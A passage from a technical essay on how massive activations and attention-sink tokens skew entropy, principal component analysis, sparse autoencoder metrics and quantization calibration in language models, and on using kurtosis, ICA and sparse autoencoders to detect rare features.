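This also limits the entropy of the shares, $H = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is zero when one component holds everything and $\log r$ when r components hold equal amounts. For a given top share, entropy is highest when the remaining r − 1 components split the rest evenly, and this maximum falls as the top share grows. Hence

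$$H \le -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1).$$

Principal component analysis subtracts the mean row first, but one token among thousands hardly moves the mean, so the result is nearly the same.

In Pythia-410M, the limits were loose in the early layers and almost exact in the middle ones, where the first token's row is very long. The alignment term αR was small there, so the length of that one row explained nearly everything. Only the ratio of B to R matters, and a model can raise it by increasing B or decreasing R. In Gemma-7B, the first token's row is long from the start, and the ratio grows because the other tokens' rows shrink.

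### The effect of sequence length

Because R is a sum over tokens, the same spike dominates a short passage more than a long one. The two largest magnitudes in the LLaMA2-7B hidden state described earlier were 2,622 and 1,547. If both belong to the first token, the other activations have a root mean square of 0.4, and the other rows have no alignment with the first, then B is about 9.27 million and each ordinary row adds 4,096 × 0.16, or about 655, to R.

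| Tokens in the passage | Top component's share, at least | Entropy, at most | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.99 | 0.1 bits | 7 bits |
| 512 | 0.97 | 0.5 bits | 9 bits |
| 2,048 | 0.87 | 1.9 bits | 11 bits |
| 4,096 | 0.78 | 3.5 bits | 12 bits |

The ordinary tokens in these rows differ only in number. A researcher measuring entropy in the same layer of the same model would find extreme compression on short questions and much less on full-length documents.

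Pooling many passages doesn't dilute the effect, because each passage has its own spike and all the spikes point in nearly the same direction. The effect depends on the number of tokens per spike. If a period in the 4,096-token passage also has a spike of the same size, as often happens in LLaMA2-7B, the top component's share rises from 0.78 to 0.87.

### Compressed content or one long row

In many models, entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and recovers near the end, a pattern researchers call a compression valley. The theorem suggests that entropy drops because the first token's row has a large norm in those layers. Some researchers have instead explained the valley as an information bottleneck, in which the model discards detail and keeps a compact summary.

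*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* provides strong evidence that the long row causes the low entropy. Across several models, the average correlation between layer-to-layer changes in the first token's length and changes in entropy was −0.9. In LLaMA3-8B, the researchers deleted the first feed-forward block's output for only the start-of-text token, which also eliminated the sinks. Entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build up their long rows in more than one stage, and the valley disappeared in those models only when the researchers removed every stage.

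The paper's text gives these figures in bits, but the corresponding plots show normalized entropy, which usually means a fraction of the maximum. If the unit were bits, a value of 0.5 would mean that one component still held at least 71 percent of the total, so the intervention would have barely undone the compression. If 0.5 means half the maximum, the change is as large as the paper claims.

Either way, the experiment doesn't show whether the other tokens' vectors are compressed. The entropy calculation includes the first token's row, so shortening that row raises the entropy even if no other row changes. A better test is to leave the model unchanged and drop that row from the calculation.

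Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance the first principal component explained with and without the first position, using the middle layer of several models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it explained 97 percent with the first position and 3 percent without it, so almost all of the apparent compression came from the first position's row in each document.

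This probably also explains a difference between models in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, which counted the principal components needed to cover a given share of the variance. The middle columns of the next table show this difference halfway through the network.

| Model | Dimensions | 90% of variance, first layer | 50%, middle layer | 90%, middle layer | 90%, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 402 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
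| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 1 | 452 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 8 | 794 | 611 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 240 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 310 | 2,279 | 1,550 |

*Model Internal Sleuthing* found that one principal component covers 90 percent of the variance in the middle of Pythia-6.9B, while covering that much in Llama-3.1-8B takes 2,051 components. Delisle and Tan, however, found that a single component covers 97 percent of the variance in the middle of the same Llama model. The two studies used different tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* recorded activations only at target words, such as nouns and verbs, so it left out the start-of-text token that normally begins a Llama input. The largest activation it found in Llama-3-8B was only about 30 to 40. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 don't normally add a start-of-text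 token, so a target word at the start of a sentence can be the spike token. The study's sentences averaged 6.5 words, which would make such spikes common.

OLMo-2 may need hundreds of components for a different reason. It normalizes the output of each block, and that design kept spikes small in experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

Classifiers trained on the hidden states also provide evidence that their content has not collapsed. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one component covers 90 percent of the variance, a small classifier identified the grammatical form of a German word 94 percent of the time and its dictionary form 76 percent of the time. The dataset has about 24,000 dictionary forms. The researchers caution that much of the second result could reflect memorization, but even memorizing thousands of words requires vectors that differ in more than one direction, so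 the remaining 10 percent of the variance evidently holds plenty of information.

Still, some signs of compression remain when the outliers are removed. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) corrects an earlier version that had included the start token of one protein model and the end token of another, both with unusually long vectors. Excluding these tokens increased the effective dimension at every reported scale, but the dimension still rose and then fell across the layers.

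There may also be some real convergence among ordinary tokens in language models. *OrthoRank* (2025) found that their normalized vectors gradually turn towards the sink token's vector in the layers after the sink appears, while the sink's own vector stays almost fixed. This raises α and means that the ordinary tokens increasingly share a direction. But in the compressed layers measured in the theorem's paper, this contribution was small compared with the effect of the first token's length.

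Those authors interpret the long row as part of how the model compresses information. They point out that vectors taken from 25 to 75 percent of the way through a model work best for classification and retrieval, beating those from early and late layers by 10 to 20 percent. But middle layers could suit these tasks because they hold richer information about each passage, a reason unrelated to entropy. To connect entropy to performance, one would need to show that entropy computed without the spike tokens also predicts performance.

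### Removing the outlier from the analysis

Dropping the first position helps but isn't always enough. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first principal component still held 99.7 percent of the variance after Delisle and Tan excluded that position, presumably because other tokens in that model also have massive activations. It is safer to exclude every token whose activation vector has a far larger norm than the rest, and to report how many tokens that removes.

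Removing the token from the analysis has a different effect from removing it from the model's input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found that the Gemma-3 models still have massive activations when the input has no start-of-text token, but their values are much smaller. Omitting the token from the input can therefore reduce the effect of outliers on the statistics, but the model is then no longer running as intended.

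Standardizing each dimension, the remedy for cosine similarity, also works well on spikes. When a column of 4,096 tokens has one enormous value, the value largely determines the standard deviation, so it lies at most 64 standard deviations from the mean. In the LLaMA2-7B example, standardizing reduces the spike's share of the total variance from 78 percent to about 0.05 percent. However, it also shrinks the ordinary tokens' values in the spike's two dimensions almost to zero.

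Standardizing the columns only works because the spike is concentrated in two coordinates. A Hadamard rotation would give the spike token a large value in every dimension, so the token would affect every column's standard deviation to some degree. After standardizing the rotated table, that one token would still account for more than half of the variance. Removing the first principal component, by contrast, works in any coordinate system.

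### When explained variance hides errors

The same problem affects a tool that interpretability researchers use to look for features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a small number of directions at a time, in the hope that each direction corresponds to a feature. Researchers usually judge it by the fraction of variance it fails to explain, here called U. If the first component holds a share w of the variance, then

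$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{first}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

An autoencoder can reproduce the first component almost perfectly because it is large and simple. The first term is then close to zero, and the reported error understates the error on everything else by a factor of 1/(1 − w), which is 33 when w = 0.97. Delisle and Tan measured a factor of about 890 for Qwen2.5-7B. Their autoencoders explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the first component.

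The outlier also made the directions that looked most important less reproducible than directions picked at random. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points and ranked each one's directions by how much the model's loss rose without them. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked directions, depending on the model, had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random directions. Several partly aligned directions can combine to form the first component in many ways, and each run arrived at a different combination.

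Subtracting the first component before training and adding it back afterwards largely solved this. At least 73 percent of the top 50 directions then recurred, and the error on the remaining variance fell by 34 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, though only by 1 to 5 percent in the other models tested. The autoencoders were still unreliable overall, with 32 to 56 percent of all their directions failing to recur.

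### Calibration matrices

Engineers also use second moments to decide which weights they can safely change. GPTQ, a common method for rounding weights to few bits, runs sample text through the model and records the inputs $x_t$ to each matrix W. It then looks for a rounding error ΔW that keeps the following quantity small:

$$\sum_t\lVert \Delta W\,x_t\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Delta W\,H\,\Delta W^\top\right),\qquad H=\sum_t x_t x_t^\top.$$

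H is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, multiplied by the number of tokens. As *GPTAQ* (2025) describes, the method rounds one weight at a time and uses the inverse of H to adjust the remaining weights so that they offset the rounding error. A token's influence on H grows with the square of its input vector's length, so a token whose vector is ten times longer than the others counts a hundred times as much.

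*MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small models for phones and laptops, describes this problem at the last matrix of the feed-forward blocks, especially in deeper layers. The first few tokens had activations about ten times larger than later ones and dominated H. If four tokens are ten times longer than the rest, they supply 44 percent of the total squared length in a 512-token sample and 9 percent in a 4,096-token sample. The developers left the first four positions out when computing H. The version that combined this with a method that rescales activations lost the least accuracy of the 4-bit versions they compared.

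Leaving these tokens out of calibration made sense partly because the developers also stored the first tokens' keys and values in advance, as PrefixQuant does, so rounding errors on those tokens did no harm. In a model that computes its spike tokens with the rounded weights, excluding them could be risky, because many models fail if their massive activations change too much.

The choice of sample text also affects how much outliers count. *On the Importance of a Multi-Scale Calibration for Quantization* (2026) points out that GPTQ's running average gives long sequences more weight than short ones, and proposes dividing each sequence's contribution by its length. That treats sequences equally, but if each sequence contains one spike, the spike in a 128-token text would count 32 times as much as the same spike in a 4,096-token text.

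A direction can dominate H without determining the result, because GPTQ uses the inverse of H, in which small eigenvalues become large. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (2026) gives an example from models that pass their hidden state through the same layers repeatedly. The first of four passes supplied 99.5 percent of the total in H, but including the other three still reduced perplexity from 14.67 to 12.97.

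Outliers can still obscure differences among the smaller directions. GPTQ keeps the inverse stable by adding a constant to the diagonal of H, commonly 1 percent of the average diagonal entry. If a spike supplies 99.5 percent of the diagonal's sum, the other directions average only 0.5 percent of the average diagonal entry. That is half the constant, so GPTQ treats most of them almost alike.

Importance measures based on the Fisher information treat long tokens differently, because they also consider how much the loss depends on each output. In the version described by *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026), the cost of an error ΔW is

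$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(g_t^\top\,\Delta W\,x_t\right)^2,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of token t's loss with respect to the matrix's output. Squaring before averaging matters because, in a fully trained model, positive and negative effects on different tokens nearly cancel.

A long input now counts heavily only if its gradient isn't correspondingly small. The gradient on spike tokens could be small or large, because RMSNorm shrinks the gradients that flow back into a long row, but a sink also collects gradients from thousands of later tokens. Measuring $g_t$ on spike tokens would show which effect is stronger.

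Some approximations that need less compute lose this advantage. K-FAC averages the inputs' products and the gradients' products separately, then combines the two averages as if inputs and gradients were unrelated. Suppose that, in a one-dimensional case, one token in 1,000 has an input 100 times larger than usual and a gradient 100 times smaller. Its true contribution is the same as any other token's. But it raises the average squared input to about 11 times the ordinary value while barely changing the average squared gradient, so K-FAC overstates how much an error raises the loss by a factor of about 11.

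### Raw hidden states and normalized inputs

How much these effects matter depends on where in the model the researcher measures activations. RMSNorm without gains gives every row the same length, so B becomes one of T equal terms. In the 4,096-token LLaMA2-7B example, the spike token's share of the total falls from 78 percent in the raw hidden state to 0.02 percent after normalization. This is why MiniCPM4's developers found the problem at the last feed-forward matrix, whose input isn't normalized.

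Learned gains can restore part of the difference, as they do in the layer of Qwen3-4B where massive activations emerge.

RMSNorm does nothing comparable for outlier dimensions. If every token has 60 in one dimension and values of magnitude 1 in the other 4,095, that dimension accounts for 47 percent of each row's squared length both before and after normalization. Principal component analysis removes a constant like this when it subtracts the mean, but GPTQ doesn't subtract the mean, so the dimension still contributes fully to H. This is appropriate for GPTQ, because an error in a weight that multiplies 60 on every token shifts every output.

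*When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) compared H for two sets of sample text at matrices that read normalized inputs. At a feed-forward matrix in the middle of Qwen3-1.7B, the two versions of H differed by 28 percent overall. Their leading eigenvectors were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, but their third eigenvectors had a similarity of only 0.25. A researcher who compared only the leading eigenvectors would wrongly conclude that the choice of text made no difference. Since a spike token has little weight at this matrix, the shared leading eigenvector probably comes from something that most tokens have in common, such as an outlier dimension.

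Attention sinks can shape a spectrum even without a row that has an unusually large norm. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* examined attention outputs, which share a component when most tokens put heavy weight on the sink. The size of that component varies across tokens with their attention to the sink. In a one-billion-parameter Qwen model, the leading component across tokens matched this pattern much more closely than expected by chance, and a gate on the attention output greatly weakened the alignment. The paper's theory assumes that all value vectors are similar in size, so it probably overstates the effect for sinks whose values are close to zero. The measured alignment doesn't depend on that assumption. Dropping the first token's row from the attention outputs wouldn't remove the alignment, because the sink's influence is spread across the rows of all tokens that attend to it.

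## What covariance cannot show about rarely active features

Even without spike tokens, a covariance matrix contains no information about how often a direction is active.

### Equal covariance, unequal kurtosis

The earlier column that was ±100 on one token in 10,000 had the same variance as a standard Gaussian but a kurtosis of 10,000. More generally, let G be a standard Gaussian variable, and let S be zero except with probability p, when it is $+1/\sqrt{p}$ or $-1/\sqrt{p}$ with equal chance. The variance of S is p × 1/p, or 1, whatever p is, but its kurtosis is

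$$\mathbb{E}[S^4] = p\cdot\frac{1}{p^2} = \frac{1}{p}.$$

If S is active on one token in 1,000, its kurtosis is 1,000.

Now suppose a hidden state has only two dimensions, with G along one and an independent S along the other. The covariance matrix is the identity, and it stays the identity however we rotate the axes. Every direction has variance 1, so principal component analysis can't single out the sparse one. Kurtosis can. Along a direction at angle θ from the sparse axis, it is

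$$3 + \left(\frac{1}{p}-3\right)\cos^4\theta.$$

For p = 1/1,000, this gives 1,000 on the axis, 252 at 45 degrees and 3.9 at 80 degrees. The same rule holds for any number of independent variables with variance 1. If a direction gives them weights $u_i$ whose squares sum to one, then

$$\mathrm{Kurt} - 3 = \sum_i u_i^4\,(\mathrm{Kurt}_i - 3).$$

### A rare feature against a Gaussian background

In a real model, a feature shares its direction with other signals. Suppose those signals form a Gaussian background with variance 1, and the feature adds 10 or −10, with equal chance, on one token in 1,000. The variance rises by 100/1,000, to 1.1. The fourth moment rises from 3 to 13.6, so the kurtosis is 13.6/1.1², or about 11. The next table keeps the strength at 10 and varies how often the feature appears.

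| Tokens with the feature | Variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 51 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 11 | 8.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 27 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0001 | 3.01 |

Variance falls steadily as the feature becomes rarer, while kurtosis peaks when the feature is active on about one token in 100. More common features raise the variance too much for the distribution to look heavy-tailed, and much rarer ones add too little to the fourth moment.

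Researchers often simplify hidden states by keeping only the top principal components, which can delete the feature in the 1-in-1,000 row. Suppose 500 of 4,096 directions have variance 2, the feature's direction has variance 1.1, and the rest have variance 1. Keeping the top 500 components removes the feature, which supplied only about 0.002 percent of the total variance. Yet on the tokens where the feature appears, it is ten times as large as a typical background value in its direction.

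Principal component analysis can miss the feature even if its direction has the largest true variance. Suppose all the other directions have variance 1. According to a standard result in random-matrix theory, the first component estimated from T tokens points noticeably towards the feature only if the feature's extra variance exceeds about $\sqrt{d/T}$. With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, that threshold is 0.2, but the feature adds only 0.1. The first component would begin to point towards the feature only with more than 410,000 tokens.

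### Where kurtosis fails as a detector

Superposition makes sparse features hard to detect by kurtosis in most directions. If a direction mixes n independent sources equally, each has weight $1/\sqrt{n}$, and by the rule above the mixture's excess kurtosis is the sources' average excess kurtosis divided by n. A mixture of 1,000 sources that each have a kurtosis of 1,000 has a kurtosis of only about 4. A coordinate that looks Gaussian may therefore be a sum of many extremely sparse features.

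When a model has many more features than dimensions, the activation along one feature's direction also includes contributions from many others. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial data with 3,200 features along random directions in 100 dimensions. In one version, each feature was active in 0.625 percent of samples. If the features are equally strong, each has a kurtosis of about 160 by itself. But along any one feature's direction, the other 3,199 contribute about 32 times as much variance as that feature does, so the kurtosis there is about 3.3, compared with 3.1 along a random direction.

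A TopK autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder that keeps only a fixed number of its largest activations, still recovered 99.9 percent of the features. It could use the fact that only about 20 features were active at once, which barely shows in the kurtosis of a single direction.

Rarity is another obstacle, because a feature that appears once per million tokens is absent from 90 percent of random samples of 100,000 tokens. If a sample does include it once, at a strength of 10 against the same background, it raises the kurtosis by only about 0.1.

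Searching for the direction with the highest kurtosis also produces false positives. In pure Gaussian noise with d dimensions, the direction through any one token has a value of about $\sqrt{d}$ on that token and ordinary values on the others. With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, its kurtosis is about 158, far above the real feature's 11. This spurious kurtosis falls to the feature's level only with at least two million tokens.

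Finally, a high kurtosis may come from a massive activation, whose value barely changes from text to text. An activation that has a constant value on one token in 4,096 and is zero elsewhere has a kurtosis of almost 4,096. So does a feature that appears equally often and responds to something in the text, such as mentions of a particular country. Kurtosis depends only on how the values are distributed, so it can't be used to distinguish a fixed bias from information about the text.

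Scaling every row to unit length doesn't solve this. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the spike token would have a value of 1 along its own direction, while each of the other 4,095 tokens would typically have a value of about 1/64. The spike would then account for half of the variance in that direction, and the kurtosis would still be about 1,000. The spike would contribute almost nothing to the total variance, but its direction would remain among the most heavy-tailed.

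### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) first whitens the data by rotating it to its principal components and rescaling each to variance 1. It then looks for a further rotation that makes the columns as non-Gaussian as possible. Whitened data has the same covariance in every rotation, so any advantage ICA has over whitened principal components must come from higher moments.

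Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied ICA to word embeddings with 300 dimensions. ICA's axes were far more non-Gaussian than the principal components and often had a recognizable meaning. The word "ferrari", for example, had large values on one axis for cars and another for Italian things. To measure how recognizable the meanings were, they scored how clearly an unrelated word stood out from the top five words on each axis. ICA scored 1.57, compared with 1.13 for principal components and 1.26 for varimax, an older rotation method.

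They also analyzed embeddings from several languages separately and used known translations to match the axes between languages. In one dataset, the matched ICA axes picked the correct translation of an English word 43 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for principal components. Applying a different random rotation and rescaling to each language's embeddings left ICA's score at 43 percent. A supervised method that learned the mapping from translation pairs scored 79 percent on the original embeddings. ICA therefore recovers only part of what the languages have in common, though far more than principal components, which use only covariance.

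Word embeddings are an easy case because each word has one row, so there are no spike tokens. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) analyzed hidden states from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, with a million tokens per layer. On GPT-2's raw hidden states, the standard ICA algorithm converged in only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling every row to length one raised that to 8, and also counting layers where 95 percent of the components had converged raised it to 10.

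In one comparison of kurtosis, random directions were close to Gaussian, directions from published sparse autoencoders had higher kurtosis, and ICA components had the highest. The ICA result shows mainly that the algorithm worked, since it searches for non-Gaussian directions. The autoencoder result is more informative because autoencoders aren't trained to maximize kurtosis. It suggests that directions useful for describing hidden states sparsely often have heavy tails.

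To check whether the ICA components could be interpreted, annotators examined 150 chosen at random and labeled 127 with high confidence. A second expert then wrote pairs of prompts for each label, one that should activate the component and one that should not. The expert judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported. The audit covered only ICA components, so it doesn't show how many principal components or random directions would have received a convincing label.

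A benchmark comparison fills part of this gap. Researchers trained a simple classifier on a few chosen components and tested whether it could recognize a concept, such as world news as the topic of an article. Components from independent component analysis (ICA) consistently beat principal components and performed about as well as features from published sparse autoencoders.

However, higher kurtosis did not mean that a component was more abstract. Liu and Han measured how many preceding words each component needed before it reached its usual activation. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer words, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. One GPT-2 component with an excess kurtosis of 298 responded to the word "after", while another with an excess kurtosis of 31 responded to the language of video games.

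ICA also can't return more components than the hidden state has dimensions. If a model represents many more features than that, most will have no component of their own.

### What sparse autoencoders find and miss

A sparse autoencoder avoids this limit by learning many more directions than there are dimensions. For every token, each direction has an activation, which is usually zero and, in the standard design, never negative. Researchers call a direction together with its activation a latent.

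Sparse autoencoders usually describe hidden states better than principal components do. When Delisle and Tan allowed both methods 64 active components per token, the autoencoders left less variance unexplained, even when the principal-component method could adapt which 64 it used. But the autoencoders still missed 12 to 33 percent of the variance outside the first component. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports that principal components did worse than most methods, including sparse autoencoders, at detecting concepts and steering models, but better than autoencoders on some tests of where a model stores a variable. Classifiers trained on labeled examples beat autoencoders at detecting concepts.

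Training an autoencoder still favors features that contribute more variance, because it minimizes squared reconstruction error. Missing a feature adds roughly its frequency times its squared strength to the average error. Korznikov and colleagues showed this effect in a version of their artificial data where the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

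The loss provides little pressure to find the rest because they account for so little of the activity. With frequencies spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as in this experiment, the rarest 57 percent of features account for only 1.4 percent of all activity, so an autoencoder could miss all of them and still explain almost all of the variance. Sparse methods can separate features that covariance mixes together, but rare features are still at a disadvantage.

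An autoencoder can also learn latents that are sparse but uninformative. In Llama-3.1, Delisle and Tan found 62 latents that together reconstructed the first principal component and were active almost exclusively on the start-of-text token. Each looks like an ideal sparse feature if judged only by how often it is active, but only 3 percent of them recurred in another training run.

TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large their activations are, so its training doesn't favor a single latent along the spike over the combinations of partly aligned latents described earlier. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on the size of activations raised the recurrence rate of the 50 most important latents from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. But 73 percent of those 50 were still partly aligned with the first component, so a direction can recur reliably between runs and still describe a spike.

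Requiring sparsity can also exclude real features. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025) studied latents active on more than 10 percent of tokens, which many researchers had suspected were training artifacts. They removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, and a new autoencoder trained on what was left learned very few dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparser latents had no such effect, so the hidden states themselves must contain signals that are active on many tokens.

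Some dense latents track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Many come in pairs pointing in opposite directions, because latent activations can't be negative and an autoencoder needs two latents to represent both directions along a line. One pair usually reconstructs most of the first principal component. The researchers explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy sums of sparse features. But a search restricted to heavy tails would miss the useful information in the latents they did explain.

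*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a simple theoretical model to examine how sparsity suppresses variation spread over many directions. In the model, one direction has a constant strength and many others have Gaussian variation. If the constant is 1 and the variation has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 100 directions, the two parts have equal average squared length. An autoencoder that ignores values below 0.3 would keep the constant but discard nearly all of the variation. Principal component analysis would instead remove the constant when it subtracts the mean, leaving only the variation.

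Loosening the sparsity limit makes a sparse autoencoder more like principal component analysis. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that an autoencoder with enough active latents could learn the directions of greatest variance. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, dense solutions began to appear at 256 active latents and were common at 512.

### Heavy tails without learning

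Language is heavy-tailed, so even an untrained model can produce sparse and easily labeled directions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia models and from copies with random weights. Another language model then wrote an explanation for each latent and used it to predict where the latent would be active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the predictions were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models.

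Accuracy dropped almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. The random copies had kept one vector per token, so a word that makes up one ten-thousandth of the text could still produce a signal absent from nearly all tokens. They also show that multiplying a mixture of sparse signals by a matrix gives another mixture of the same signals. Their toy experiments suggest that random nonlinear layers may make the signals look even sparser.

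The models did differ in how widely a latent's strongest activations were spread across tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in the random copies these activations stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. Word frequencies alone can therefore produce heavy tails and a convincing label, while a latent that responds strongly to many different words is better evidence of something the model learned.

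Korznikov and colleagues raise a similar doubt about benchmarks. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while holding some of the components at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for classification, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge. In one version, the directions only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so a direction could still move enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was initially at right angles to it. Still, the small differences in scores mean that a good score doesn't establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

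### Testing whether a heavy tail reflects a feature

Recomputing the kurtosis without spike tokens is a useful first check. In the earlier example with one entry of 1,280 in 4,096 tokens, dropping that token lowers the kurtosis along its dimension from 4,074 to 3. A feature that appears on ordinary tokens would keep its heavy tail. As with principal components, the tokens to drop are those with unusually long rows. Choosing them by their value along the tested direction would make any heavy tail disappear. The check would also eliminate a real feature that marks the beginning of a document.

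The next step is to test whether the activation depends on the meaning of the text, and Liu and Han's prompt pairs are a good example of how to do this. Their video-game component scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon, but only 0.2 on a sentence with nearly the same structure about leaving before dinner. A constant spike on the first token would score the same on both. The activation should follow the proposed meaning when the wording and position change, and it should do so more reliably than in a model with random weights. Some context dependence isn't enough, because whether a period becomes a spike token can also depend on what comes before it, as in Mistral-7B.

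A causal test is also necessary, but setting the direction to zero is a poor one, because many models fail when their massive activations are set to zero even though those values carry almost no information about the text. Autoencoders complicate the test further. Delisle and Tan split the contribution of each important latent into a part along the first principal component and a part orthogonal to it. Removing only the orthogonal part caused 88 to 100 percent of the damage in four models. The orthogonal parts of different latents normally cancel, so much of the latents' apparent importance probably came from disturbing that cancellation.

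Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether a component is necessary for a behavior, whether it is sufficient, and whether changing it affects that behavior more than other behaviors. Their framework also includes swapping activations between inputs, which is particularly useful for separating spikes from features. A researcher can copy the value along one direction from a token in one text to the same position in another. If the direction represents French, copying the value from a French text should shift the model's predictions towards French. If the direction carries a constant spike on the first token, the copied value is almost identical to the original, so the predictions should not change.

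Steering can also show that a direction affects a model's output but has no fixed meaning. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues pushed the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B along pairs of dense latents, then used a language model to classify which latent's typical examples each continuation resembled. The result was uncertain in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. These directions may track whichever topic is active in a passage, in which case no single label would describe them.

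Liu and Han come closest to applying all these tests to heavy-tailed directions. Besides using the prompt pairs, they removed the components most closely tied to a topic, which weakened a classifier for that topic more than classifiers for others. When they removed only a few components, the effect was more selective than with published autoencoders. However, they measured the effect on classifiers attached to the model, not on the text it predicts. They also sampled token positions uniformly, so their kurtosis values include first tokens. Recomputing these values without the spike tokens would show which components, if any, have heavy tails because of a constant.
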